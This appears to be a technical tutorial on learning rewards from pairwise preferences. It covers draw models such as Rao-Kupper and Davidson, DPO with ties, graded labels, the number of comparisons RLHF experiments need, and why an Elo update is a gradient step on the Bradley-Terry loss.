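*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) describes the advantages of Davidson's version. With draws excluded, the remaining verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The best fit makes each item's wins plus half its draws equal to their expected value under the model. If every item meets every other equally often, the ranking is therefore the same as in a league table with two points for a win and one for a draw, whatever the value of $\delta$.

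The table compares the models for two clips whose true difference is one point. With $\theta = 5$ and $\delta = 4$, equal clips draw two times in three under both models. The last two rows show what a plain Bradley-Terry fit would estimate from unlimited verdicts.

| True difference of 1 point | Rao-Kupper, $\theta = 5$ | Davidson, $\delta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.352 | 0.264 |
| Draw | 0.579 | 0.639 |
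| B wins | 0.069 | 0.097 |
| Fitted difference, counting draws as one half | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Fitted difference, dropping draws | 1.64 | 1.00 |

Counting a draw as half a win understates the true difference under both models. Dropping draws gives the correct difference if Davidson's model is true, but overstates it by 64% if the Rao-Kupper model is true. How often a judge declares draws on lopsided pairs indicates which model fits that judge better. At a true difference of three points, draws make up 19% of comparisons under the Rao-Kupper model and 46% under Davidson's.

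### When the judge has to pick a winner

Many collections of judgements offer no draw button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the consequence on two assumptions: that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, and that a judge who sees a draw but has to choose picks at random. A's share of the verdicts is then its probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. The plain Bradley-Terry model fits that share with the difference

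$$\hat d = d + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

With $\theta = 5$ and $d = 1$ again, A wins outright with probability 0.352 and draws with probability 0.579. Counting each draw as half a win gives A an expected score of 0.642. The log-odds of 0.642 are 0.583, so the fit underestimates the true difference by about 42%. The logarithm in the formula always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the fit always shrinks differences. The shrinkage is at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.96 points here.

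The common rule of labelling a draw as one half has the same bias. The loss is linear in the label, so a label of one half has the same average effect as choosing 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, but with less noise.

If all differences shrank by the same factor, the best policy would not change, but small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. At $\theta = 5$, a one-point difference shrinks to 58% of its size and a three-point difference to 72%. In the earlier example, the robot falls in half its attempts to run, with falling worth 0 and running 3. If shuffling is worth 1.6, the robot should shuffle, because trying to run is worth only 1.5 on average. But if the judge compares each gait only with falling, the fitted values are 0.99 for shuffling and 2.15 for running, with falling still at 0. Trying to run then appears to be worth 1.07, so the robot wrongly chooses to run.

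The shrunken differences also don't add up. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, the formula gives 0.58 for each step, which adds up to 1.17, but it gives 1.30 for A against C. No single set of scores can match all three differences, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

All of this assumes that judges who see no clear difference pick at random when forced to choose. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who perceives a difference below the threshold still has a faint impression of which clip is better. If judges followed that impression, they would pick A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the plain fit would recover the true difference of one point. Withholding the draw button would then be better than offering it and counting draws as one half. An experimenter could test whether judges guess or follow their impression by showing people the same pairs with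 and without the button. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no draws labelled by people, which they name as their main limitation.

### Training on draws

Most experiments with draws use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the original model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. DPO then applies the preference loss to these scores.

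Chen and colleagues tested DPO on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation entered as the winner, made the results worse. When they instead entered the tied pairs as draws and replaced Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, the trained models performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original model.

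Training with draws helps the model recognise new pairs that are nearly equal. After training on clear pairs only, the score differences on tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2 points, so the model was often almost certain about these pairs. Training with draws under the Rao-Kupper model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 points. The experiment shows that recording a draw as a narrow win does harm, but it did not test the common rule of labelling a draw as one half.

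Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to find the draws in a collection of more than 160,000 human comparisons. One model labelled 847 comparisons as draws and the other labelled 3,553. DPO with the Rao-Kupper model outperformed ordinary DPO by a margin that grew with the share of draws in the training data. The margin was largest when all the training data were draws, but ordinary DPO was a weak baseline there because it could learn only from forced choices between near-equal answers.

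They also tried correcting the bias without using draws, by solving their formula for the true difference during training. A very small language model's accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 53% to 60% at $\theta = 5$. A larger model trained with the correction won 56% of decided comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO when judged by one AI model, and 54% when judged by another. But in a simulation where they knew the true reward, modelling the draws reduced the average error in the score differences by only 0.02 to 0.04. The bias follows from the theory, but its size in practice is still uncertain.

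### Does a draw mean that two items are equal?

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models both assume that draws are most likely between equals, and that the probability of a draw depends only on the difference in scores. Data from tournaments between language models contradict the second assumption and cast doubt on the first. In an *arena*, users put a question to two anonymous language models and choose the better answer or declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three arena datasets with a total of about 160,000 contests, of which 30 to 40% were draws.

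The researchers went through the contests in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Ignoring draws raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5 to 3.0% on average across four rating systems, even though the contests being predicted still included draws. Elo ratings gained the most, but the absolute gains were small. On one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come just from making fewer updates.

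The draws depended more on the questions than on the contestants. Tang and colleagues had a language model grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and objectivity, and found that a draw was 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two contestants' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.

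In chess, by contrast, the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, analysed 149,731 games of correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and can consult chess programs. The games were between players 50 rating points apart, and draws became steadily more common as the pair's average rating rose. About 95% of games between top players end in a draw.

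Glickman's model keeps Davidson's weights for wins and losses but lets the weight for a draw grow with the average strength of the pair. Leaving out the advantage of playing white, the draw's weight is

$$e^{\beta_0 + (1+\beta_1)m},$$

where $m$ is the average of the two scores. If $\beta_1 = 0$, this is Davidson's model with $\delta = e^{\beta_0}$. If $\beta_1$ is positive, stronger pairs draw more often. The International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted the new rating system in 2023, because ratings at the top had stagnated under its old Elo-based one.

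Counting draws as one half causes stagnation, as a calculation with Davidson's weights shows. A true difference of one point appears as 0.66 among players who draw a third of their games with equals, but as only 0.05 among players who draw 95% of them. The same could happen with clips of a robot. If judges call more draws once every gait looks competent, the fitted reward will flatten out among the good gaits, where the agent needs to detect small differences.

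The two studies are compatible. If easy questions or strong players make draws more common but don't change the odds of winning versus losing, the decisive results still follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the only harm in ignoring draws is the lost data. An arena would lose a modest share of its data, but top-level correspondence chess would lose 19 games out of 20, so Glickman models the draws.

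The arena result does not carry over directly to reward models. An arena rates a language model's general ability, and a draw on an easy question is weak evidence of that. A reward model for language scores one answer to one question. If both answers to an easy question are correct, they deserve equal rewards, and the draw is accurate evidence. The same is true of two clips in which the robot lies still. The objection to draws is stronger when the ratings describe policies, each of which produces many different clips.

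A judge may also report some kinds of difference more readily than others. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026), an AI judge lists the features on which two texts differ. In the paper's model, the judge is more likely to omit a feature when the texts score similarly on it, but each feature also has its own baseline rate of mention. A judge of walking robots might likewise report every fall but rarely mention a slight limp.

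### Soft labels from several judges

If seven judges out of ten choose clip A, the system can record a soft label of 0.7. Because the loss is linear in the label, this has the same effect as entering the ten verdicts separately, each with a tenth of the weight, but takes less storage.

A label that averages several judgements can hide whether the judges disagreed. Ten judges who all call a draw and ten who split five against five both produce a label of 0.5, although the first group sees no difference and the second disagrees about which clip is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* allows for disagreement by letting the distribution of an answer's quality have two peaks, one for each group of judges. The method can also use grades of good, normal or bad for each answer, which indicate absolute as well as relative quality.

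Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling judges that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer, so that one judge's grade estimates how a group would vote. They assume only that the grades, averaged over judges, equal the true share of people who prefer the answer. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If judges can choose only A or B, the label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also choose a draw, the label could be 1 in 60% of cases and one half in 40%, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer grades of this kind make a reward model less able to fit noise.

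In the experiment, smaller models were trained on labels ranging from coarse to fine, all drawn from a large reward model's probabilities. The table shows their accuracy on a benchmark outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

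Most of the benefit came from adding the draw. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the differences were below one percentage point. The experimenters generated the grades so that their averages were correct, so the table shows how much grades would help if people's grades were unbiased. The experiment did not test whether people can estimate a vote that well.

### Stated strength of preference

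In practice, judges usually choose from a list of phrases, which developers then turn into numbers. Some developers throw away most of the detail. For Llama 3, Meta collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded judgements at the other two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to keep the detail, with typical settings from earlier work.

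| Judge's answer | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Difference the soft label aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.6 |

A *margin* $m$ changes the loss for a win from $-\ln\sigma(x)$ to $-\ln\sigma(x - m)$. If the winner is already three points ahead, the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ has magnitude 0.05 for an ordinary win and 0.5 for a win with a margin of three, so the margin makes training push the scores apart more strongly. The term $\sigma(x - m)$ is the probability of a win in the Rao-Kupper model, with the margin in place of the threshold $\ln\theta$.

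A weight multiplies the loss, so a "significantly better" counts as three ordinary wins. It makes a verdict more influential without giving the score difference a target. If A is "significantly better" in every showing, the best difference is still infinite. A soft label does set a finite target. (Developers also soften labels to guard against mistaken verdicts, which is a different purpose and needs no grades from the judge.)

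In all three methods, someone has to choose the numbers by guessing what judges mean by "slightly". Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate this from the data. Their model divides the range of possible score differences into bands, one for each grade, and training adjusts the boundaries between bands along with the rewards. With only three grades (A better, draw, B better) and symmetrical boundaries, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Liu, Pan and colleagues had argued against using that model for reward learning, on the grounds that an agent has no use for the probability of a draw and that five grades would require several boundaries, which would be slow to tune by hand. The second objection doesn't apply when the boundaries are learned.

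As with the plain loss, the rewards can grow without limit if the model fits every judgement, and the boundaries grow with them. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalise large boundaries.

They compared the methods on two datasets in which people had graded pairs of answers on a seven-point scale, using three language models and two benchmarks, for twelve tests in total. The version with symmetrical boundaries had the highest accuracy in seven tests and averaged 71.1% over all twelve, against 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. The lead is modest, but none of the methods with hand-picked numbers was reliably second, so a developer could not have known in advance which of them to use.

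Learned boundaries had a larger advantage at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out comparisons, the model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Reward models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, and given boundaries afterwards, predicted the exact grade at most 16% of the time and came within one grade at most 49% of the time.

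Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method made fewer and milder mistakes than a plain Bradley-Terry model. On one benchmark it ranked 282 pairs wrongly instead of 433, and the average score difference on the wrongly ranked pairs was 0.5 instead of 3.8. The smaller score difference is harder to interpret than the lower error count, because the penalty on the boundaries also holds down the scale of the rewards, so part of the drop may be only a change of units.

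## How many comparisons does it take?

Published experiments have used between ten and 40,000 comparisons for a single task. The number depends on how hard the task is, how good the agent has to be, how much the system has learned about the robot's environment before the first comparison, and whether a person or a script does the judging. Most of the figures below come from scripts that look up the true reward and always pick the higher-scoring clip, instantly and for free. A person takes a few seconds and sometimes picks the wrong clip.

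### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn standard benchmark tasks without seeing the reward. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and received a sentence or two of instructions per task. For the walker, they were asked to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to settle near-ties by its height.

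People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, which took 35 minutes to an hour per task at three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also trained agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a script, and on the true reward. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful as a scripted one to equally useful. But on the four-legged Ant, human answers worked better than scripted ones. People had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this helped more than the small bonus for uprightness in the true reward.

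The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, about five hours of work, and the results varied:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with a scripted judge got close to that level but learned more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never caught up.
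- On the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on the true score rarely passes another car by luck, so it has little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent beat the one trained on the true score.

On most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. The worst case was Qbert, where the agent with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace of their work all contributed to the gap between human and scripted answers. The human results are also less certain than the scripted ones, because each comes from a single training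 run. A researcher, rather than a contractor, judged two of the eight robot tasks.

The researchers also used their own comparisons to teach three behaviours that had no reward function. The one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips after 900 comparisons, and the two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800, each in under an hour. A car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons.

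"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. It concludes that further savings on human answers would soon bring diminishing returns. That holds for contractors watching video games, but further savings would still matter where the judges' time is expensive.

### What mattered in 2017

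Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the system at a time. They used a scripted judge for these tests, with 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game.

**Clips or single frames.** On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing 1.5-second clips and would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. The model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Judges need almost as long to compare single frames as to compare clips, so clips make better use of their time.

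Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly and produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier. The reward model had learned only the part of the reward that showed up in early behaviour, and the agent then pursued that part to extremes. In the full system for the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The rest were collected at a falling rate, which had halved by the time the agent had taken two million steps.

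To decide which pairs to show the judge, the full system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and picked those on which its three networks disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

Learning from comparisons worked better than learning from exact total rewards on the robot tasks but not on Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed differences in scale.

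### Giving the judge something worth comparing

Clips of an untrained robot are hard to judge and teach the reward model little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the robot explore before anyone judges it. During this phase, the agent's reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. States far from anything familiar earn the most, so the robot learns to move in many different ways. After 10,000 steps the judge starts work, with much more varied clips to compare.

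Lee and colleagues' other change was to use an algorithm that stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. The 2017 algorithms learned only from fresh experience, which is wasteful but safe when the reward keeps changing. Stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so their system recalculates all of them after each refit.

With 1,400 scripted answers, their agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A modernised version of the 2017 method did worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. In a test on a four-legged walker, recalculating the old rewards greatly improved the results, and exploring first improved them further.

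The 1,400 answers are twice the 700 from 2017, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark tasks were different and the true-reward agent that Lee and colleagues had to match used a more efficient algorithm. The number of comparisons needed always depends on the task and the performance to be matched.

Their tests with people, again the researchers themselves, suggest a larger reduction. They taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. Nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale, so the eighteenfold drop is only a rough guide. With 200 comparisons, they taught a walker to use both legs. The benchmark's hand-written reward had produced a walker that got top scores while walking on one leg.

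### Getting more out of each answer

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, we might assume that the judge also prefers A to C, and record that third comparison without asking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a method called SeqRank on this idea in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In its better version, the judge compares each new clip with the best clip so far. If the new clip loses, the system records one comparison. If it wins, the system records a win over every earlier clip, because the previous best had already beaten all the others, directly or indirectly.

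When clips arrive in random order, the $k$-th clip is the best so far with probability $1/k$, and then yields $k-1$ comparisons. Otherwise it yields one. The average is

$$\frac{1}{k}(k-1) + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot 1 = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which approaches two comparisons per answer. Ten answers give about 16 comparisons, and fifty give about 93.

The inferred comparisons add no new constraint on the order of the clips, because any reward model that scores A above B and B above C also scores A above C. They do give some clips more weight during training, and the method changes which clips the judge sees, since every question includes the current favourite. Either effect could explain an improvement. One mistaken win for a new clip also creates a false win over every better clip before it.

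Hwang and colleagues compared SeqRank with the ordinary method, giving both the same number of answers on each task from a scripted judge that never erred. SeqRank's average reward was 29.0% higher over five locomotion tasks, and its average success rate was 25.0% higher over six tasks with a robot arm (82% against 66%). These percentages don't measure how many fewer answers SeqRank would need to match the ordinary method. Most of the locomotion gain came from one four-legged walker, whose reward was 729 with SeqRank and 354 with the ordinary method. Over the other four tasks, the improvement was about 13%. The number of answers differed greatly between tasks. Both methods got 200 for a running Cheetah and 40,000 for a walking humanoid, which still reached only 60% of the reward of an agent trained on the true reward.

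Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on 35 people. Five of them trained a Cheetah from scratch with 200 answers each, and SeqRank's agents earned 47.7% more reward than the ordinary method's. The other thirty gave 20 answers each to adjust an agent that had already trained on scripted answers. Participants rated their satisfaction with SeqRank at 3.93 out of five, and with ordinary comparisons at 2.20. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with a favourite they already knew. The reward result comes from only five people, but SeqRank was also more comfortable for the judges, an advantage that experiments with scripted answers cannot measure.

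A judge can also rank several items at once. The usual model for this is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For three items,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}} \cdot \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}}.$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the judge gives the correct ranking 49% of the time. A ranking of five items implies ten pairwise comparisons, but only 120 rankings are possible, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a single win or loss.

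Long rankings tire people, but not an AI judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images as well as text, to rank still frames of a simulated robot arm by how close the task was to completion. They ran each method five times on three tasks, choosing the frames at random. The table shows how often the final policy succeeded.

| What the AI judge did | Calls to the judge | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
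|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared two frames | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Described two frames, then compared them | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Ranked three frames | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranked four frames | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranked five frames | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| (No judge: true reward) | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings show no reliable advantage. They look better on Door Close and worse on Drawer Open, but each method had only five runs, and the standard errors on the harder tasks are mostly 12 to 20 percentage points. Breaking each ranking into pairs and fitting the ordinary preference loss worked about as well as the Plackett-Luce model. When Katkuri and colleagues cut the budget for Drawer Open to 182 rankings of three frames, average success fell to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. The paper cites theoretical work in which rankings use data more efficiently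 than separate pairs, but that result assumes the judge's rankings follow the model.

### Choosing the questions

If the reward model already gives one clip a 99% chance of winning, it will probably learn nothing from the judge's answer. Choosing pairs that the model rates near 50% avoids this problem, but it can also waste questions on clips that are equally good. An ensemble helps to separate those pairs from the ones the model is uncertain about. If three networks all predict 50%, the clips are probably equally good. If they predict 95%, 50% and 5%, the model is uncertain and can learn from the answer.

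This reasoning is sound but incomplete, and results have been mixed since the 2017 experiments. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs, by either rule, beat random choice on the four-legged walker but made no difference on two simpler robots.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, offer an explanation: the networks may disagree about the reward in situations that a good policy would never reach, such as different ways of lying on the floor. Settling those disagreements doesn't help the agent. Their method works with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. It trains several reward models, and for each one a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a given state. It then looks for the two trajectories $A$ and $B$ that maximise

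$$\big|\,(V_i(A) - V_j(A)) - (V_i(B) - V_j(B))\,\big|,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose that one function gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, while another gives them 5 and 9. The first function puts A ahead by 6 and the second puts B ahead by 4, so the expression equals 10. A judge's answer would count strongly against one of them.

With only ten questions per task, the choice of questions made a large difference. Across seven robot-arm tasks, random questions led to an average score of 58, where 100 is about expert level. Questions chosen by disagreement about the reward led to 57, and questions chosen by disagreement about value led to 83. All three versions handled the answers in the same way, so the gain comes from the choice of questions. Ten questions were enough only because the agent already had a large store of recorded behaviour to learn from.

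An agent that gathers its own experience can also seek out uncertain situations. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, trained an agent that predicts the results of possible actions before acting. It favors plans with a high predicted reward and adds a bonus for plans whose reward, consequences or long-term value are uncertain under its models. To choose which clips to compare, it scores each pair by the average probability that the first clip wins plus the spread of that probability across an ensemble of networks. The score is highest when most of the networks give the first clip a high probability of winning and a few give it a low one, so the judge mostly sees clips that are predicted to be good but might not be.

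Nabail and colleagues tested the agent on ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted judge and budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers. Averaged over all of training, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 69% with the bonuses alone and 63% without either the bonuses or the special choice of questions. An agent that learns in fewer steps of practice has a higher average. Every method had the same number of answers, so the experiment shows that the agent learned faster, but only indirectly that it needed fewer answers.

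*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to measure uncertainty that takes less computation than training several networks. The system trains one network on a few initial comparisons and records its weights at each step. It finds the few directions in which the weights moved most, then adjusts the network only along those directions. This leaves so few numbers to adjust that the system can keep a full probability distribution over them. It updates the distribution after every answer and uses it to choose the next question.

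### Learning about the world first

A reward model that starts from random weights has to use the judge's answers to learn both what matters in the robot's world and what the judge wants, though only the second requires a judge. The method of Yang, Hsu and colleagues learns the first from recorded behaviour without any rewards. It trains a network to predict which states the robot will visit after a given action, and a policy that takes the task as an input, in the form of a vector of a few hundred numbers. It then fits this vector to the judgements, which gives it both a reward and a policy. The full method also uses the same judgements to fine-tune the networks afterwards.

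The researchers tested it on 16 simulated tasks with a scripted judge and 2,000 comparisons per task. When they cut the number to 200 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, performance fell by only about 10%. On the four walker tasks, the new method's average return was 763, compared with 254 for the best of five earlier methods. Part of that gap arose because the recordings came from agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states and contained little good behaviour for the earlier methods to learn from. The recordings also limited the new method. It scored 6 out of a possible 1,000 on a task where a point had to reach the bottom right corner of a maze, because the recordings rarely included that corner and no number of comparisons could make up for this.

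The advantage was smaller when people made the comparisons. On two tasks with a robot hand, the method scored 70 and 89, while an earlier method scored 76 and 75. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best earlier method.

### What theory predicts

The simplest case is a single pair of clips. If the judge prefers A with probability $p$, then $n$ independent answers measure the difference in scores with a standard error of about

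$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

To get this down to 0.1 points takes 400 answers if the clips are equal, and about 2,200 if they are three points apart. Halving the error always takes four times as many answers. (This is for a batch fit. An Elo rating that moves by a fixed proportion of the surprise never settles completely.)

A reward model that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features has $d$ weights to learn. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved a bound on the number of comparisons for this case, using a procedure that consults the judge only when necessary. The system keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the agent produces a trajectory, the system checks whether these functions agree on how much better it is than one fixed reference trajectory. If they agree to within a tolerance $\eta$, the system uses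 that value without a new comparison. Otherwise, the judge compares the two trajectories $m$ times, and the system converts the share of wins into a difference in scores.

Each trajectory that needs a question tells the system about a new combination of the $d$ weights, so this can happen only about $d$ times. For the errors in these measurements not to add up, each one needs $m \approx d/(\alpha^2\eta^2)$ answers, where $\alpha$ is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point within the range of possible differences. Multiplying the two gives a total of about

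$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 \eta^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors. The amount of experience that the agent needs does not appear in the formula. An agent may practise for a million steps or a billion, and the judge's workload depends only on how complicated the reward is. This agrees with the 2017 finding that judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience were enough.

The bound grows quickly with the range of scores because the logistic curve flattens at large differences, which makes the slope $\alpha$ small. If trajectories can differ by three points instead of one, the bound is 19 times as large, and if they can differ by ten, it is 19 million times as large. The procedure is also impractical as it stands, because a person who sees the same pair a hundred times will remember the previous answer, so the hundred answers would not be independent.

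In practice, agents need far fewer comparisons than the bound allows. The true rewards in the 2017 robot tasks were quadratic functions of the inputs. For a walker with 17 observations and six forces, such a function has 299 coefficients, so $d^2$ is about 89,000, and dividing by two small numbers makes the bound larger still. The neural network that Christiano and colleagues used would have nearly 5,800 weights for a robot of that size, and 700 comparisons were enough to train it. The bound is higher because it covers the worst-case reward function and requires an accurate score for every trajectory the agent produces. A robot can learn to walk with less accurate scores, such as ones that misjudge which of two falls is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues make a similar point mathematically. They show that the set of possible value functions for the best policy is often far simpler than the set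 of possible rewards, so a system that asks only about those value functions should need fewer answers.

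## What is an Elo update, and how does it relate to the Bradley-Terry loss?

The systems described so far store the judge's verdicts and fit a reward model to them. An Elo system stores only a *rating* for each item, which here is a trajectory or clip.

### The formula

Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the current ratings of A and B. The *expected score* of A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(Q_B - Q_A)/400}}.$$

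If there are no draws, this is the probability that A wins. With the actual result $\mu$ recorded as in the preference loss, the *Elo update* is

$$Q_A \leftarrow Q_A + K(\mu - p), \qquad Q_B \leftarrow Q_B - K(\mu - p).$$

The constant $K$, called the *K-factor*, is the most that a rating can move after one result. With $K = 32$, a clip that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points. A clip rated 400 points above its opponent gains 2.9 points if it wins and drops 29.1 if it loses.

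When both players have the same $K$, the loser's rating falls by exactly as much as the winner's rises, so the average rating never changes. This fixes the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Many chess federations use a larger $K$ for newcomers than for established players, so the average can drift. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) accordingly writes the update with a separate constant for each player.

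### The update is a gradient step

The term $\mu - p$ is the surprise that also drives the training of a reward model. Give every item its own score $R$, measured in log-odds, and let $x = R_A - R_B$, so that $p = \sigma(x)$. As before, the slope of the preference loss $\ell$ for a single comparison is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = -(\mu - p).$$

Raising $R_A$ by one raises $x$ by one, and raising $R_B$ by one lowers it by one, so

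$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_A} = -(\mu-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_B} = +(\mu-p).$$

The derivative with respect to every other item's score is zero. A gradient step moves each score against its derivative by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + \eta(\mu-p), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - \eta(\mu-p).$$

To convert log-odds to rating points, multiply both sides by $c = 400/\ln 10$. The result is the Elo update, with $K = c\,\eta$.

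In machine learning, this procedure is called *stochastic gradient descent*. Each step uses the gradient for one comparison, or a small batch, instead of all the data. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size.

According to Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, Elo took the expected score from Thurstone's model but did not derive the update this way. He justified it as common sense that a rating should rise when a player does better than expected. Explicit derivations came decades later, including one in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019).

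Elo's original curve was the normal one, and with that curve the match is only approximate. For a general curve $P(x)$, the gradient step is the surprise multiplied by

$$\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)\,(1-P(x))}.$$

Szczecinski shows that this factor is constant only if $P$ is logistic. For the normal curve $\Phi(x)$, it is 1.60 when the ratings are equal and 2.43 when $x = 2$, so a true gradient step would be about 1.5 times as large at $x = 2$ for the same gap between result and prediction. Elo's rule omits the factor, which Szczecinski considers unimportant in practice because stochastic gradient descent is itself approximate.

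### Points and log-odds

The constant $c$ is about 173.7, so one unit of log-odds is 173.7 rating points.

| Rating difference | Log-odds | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 173.7 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

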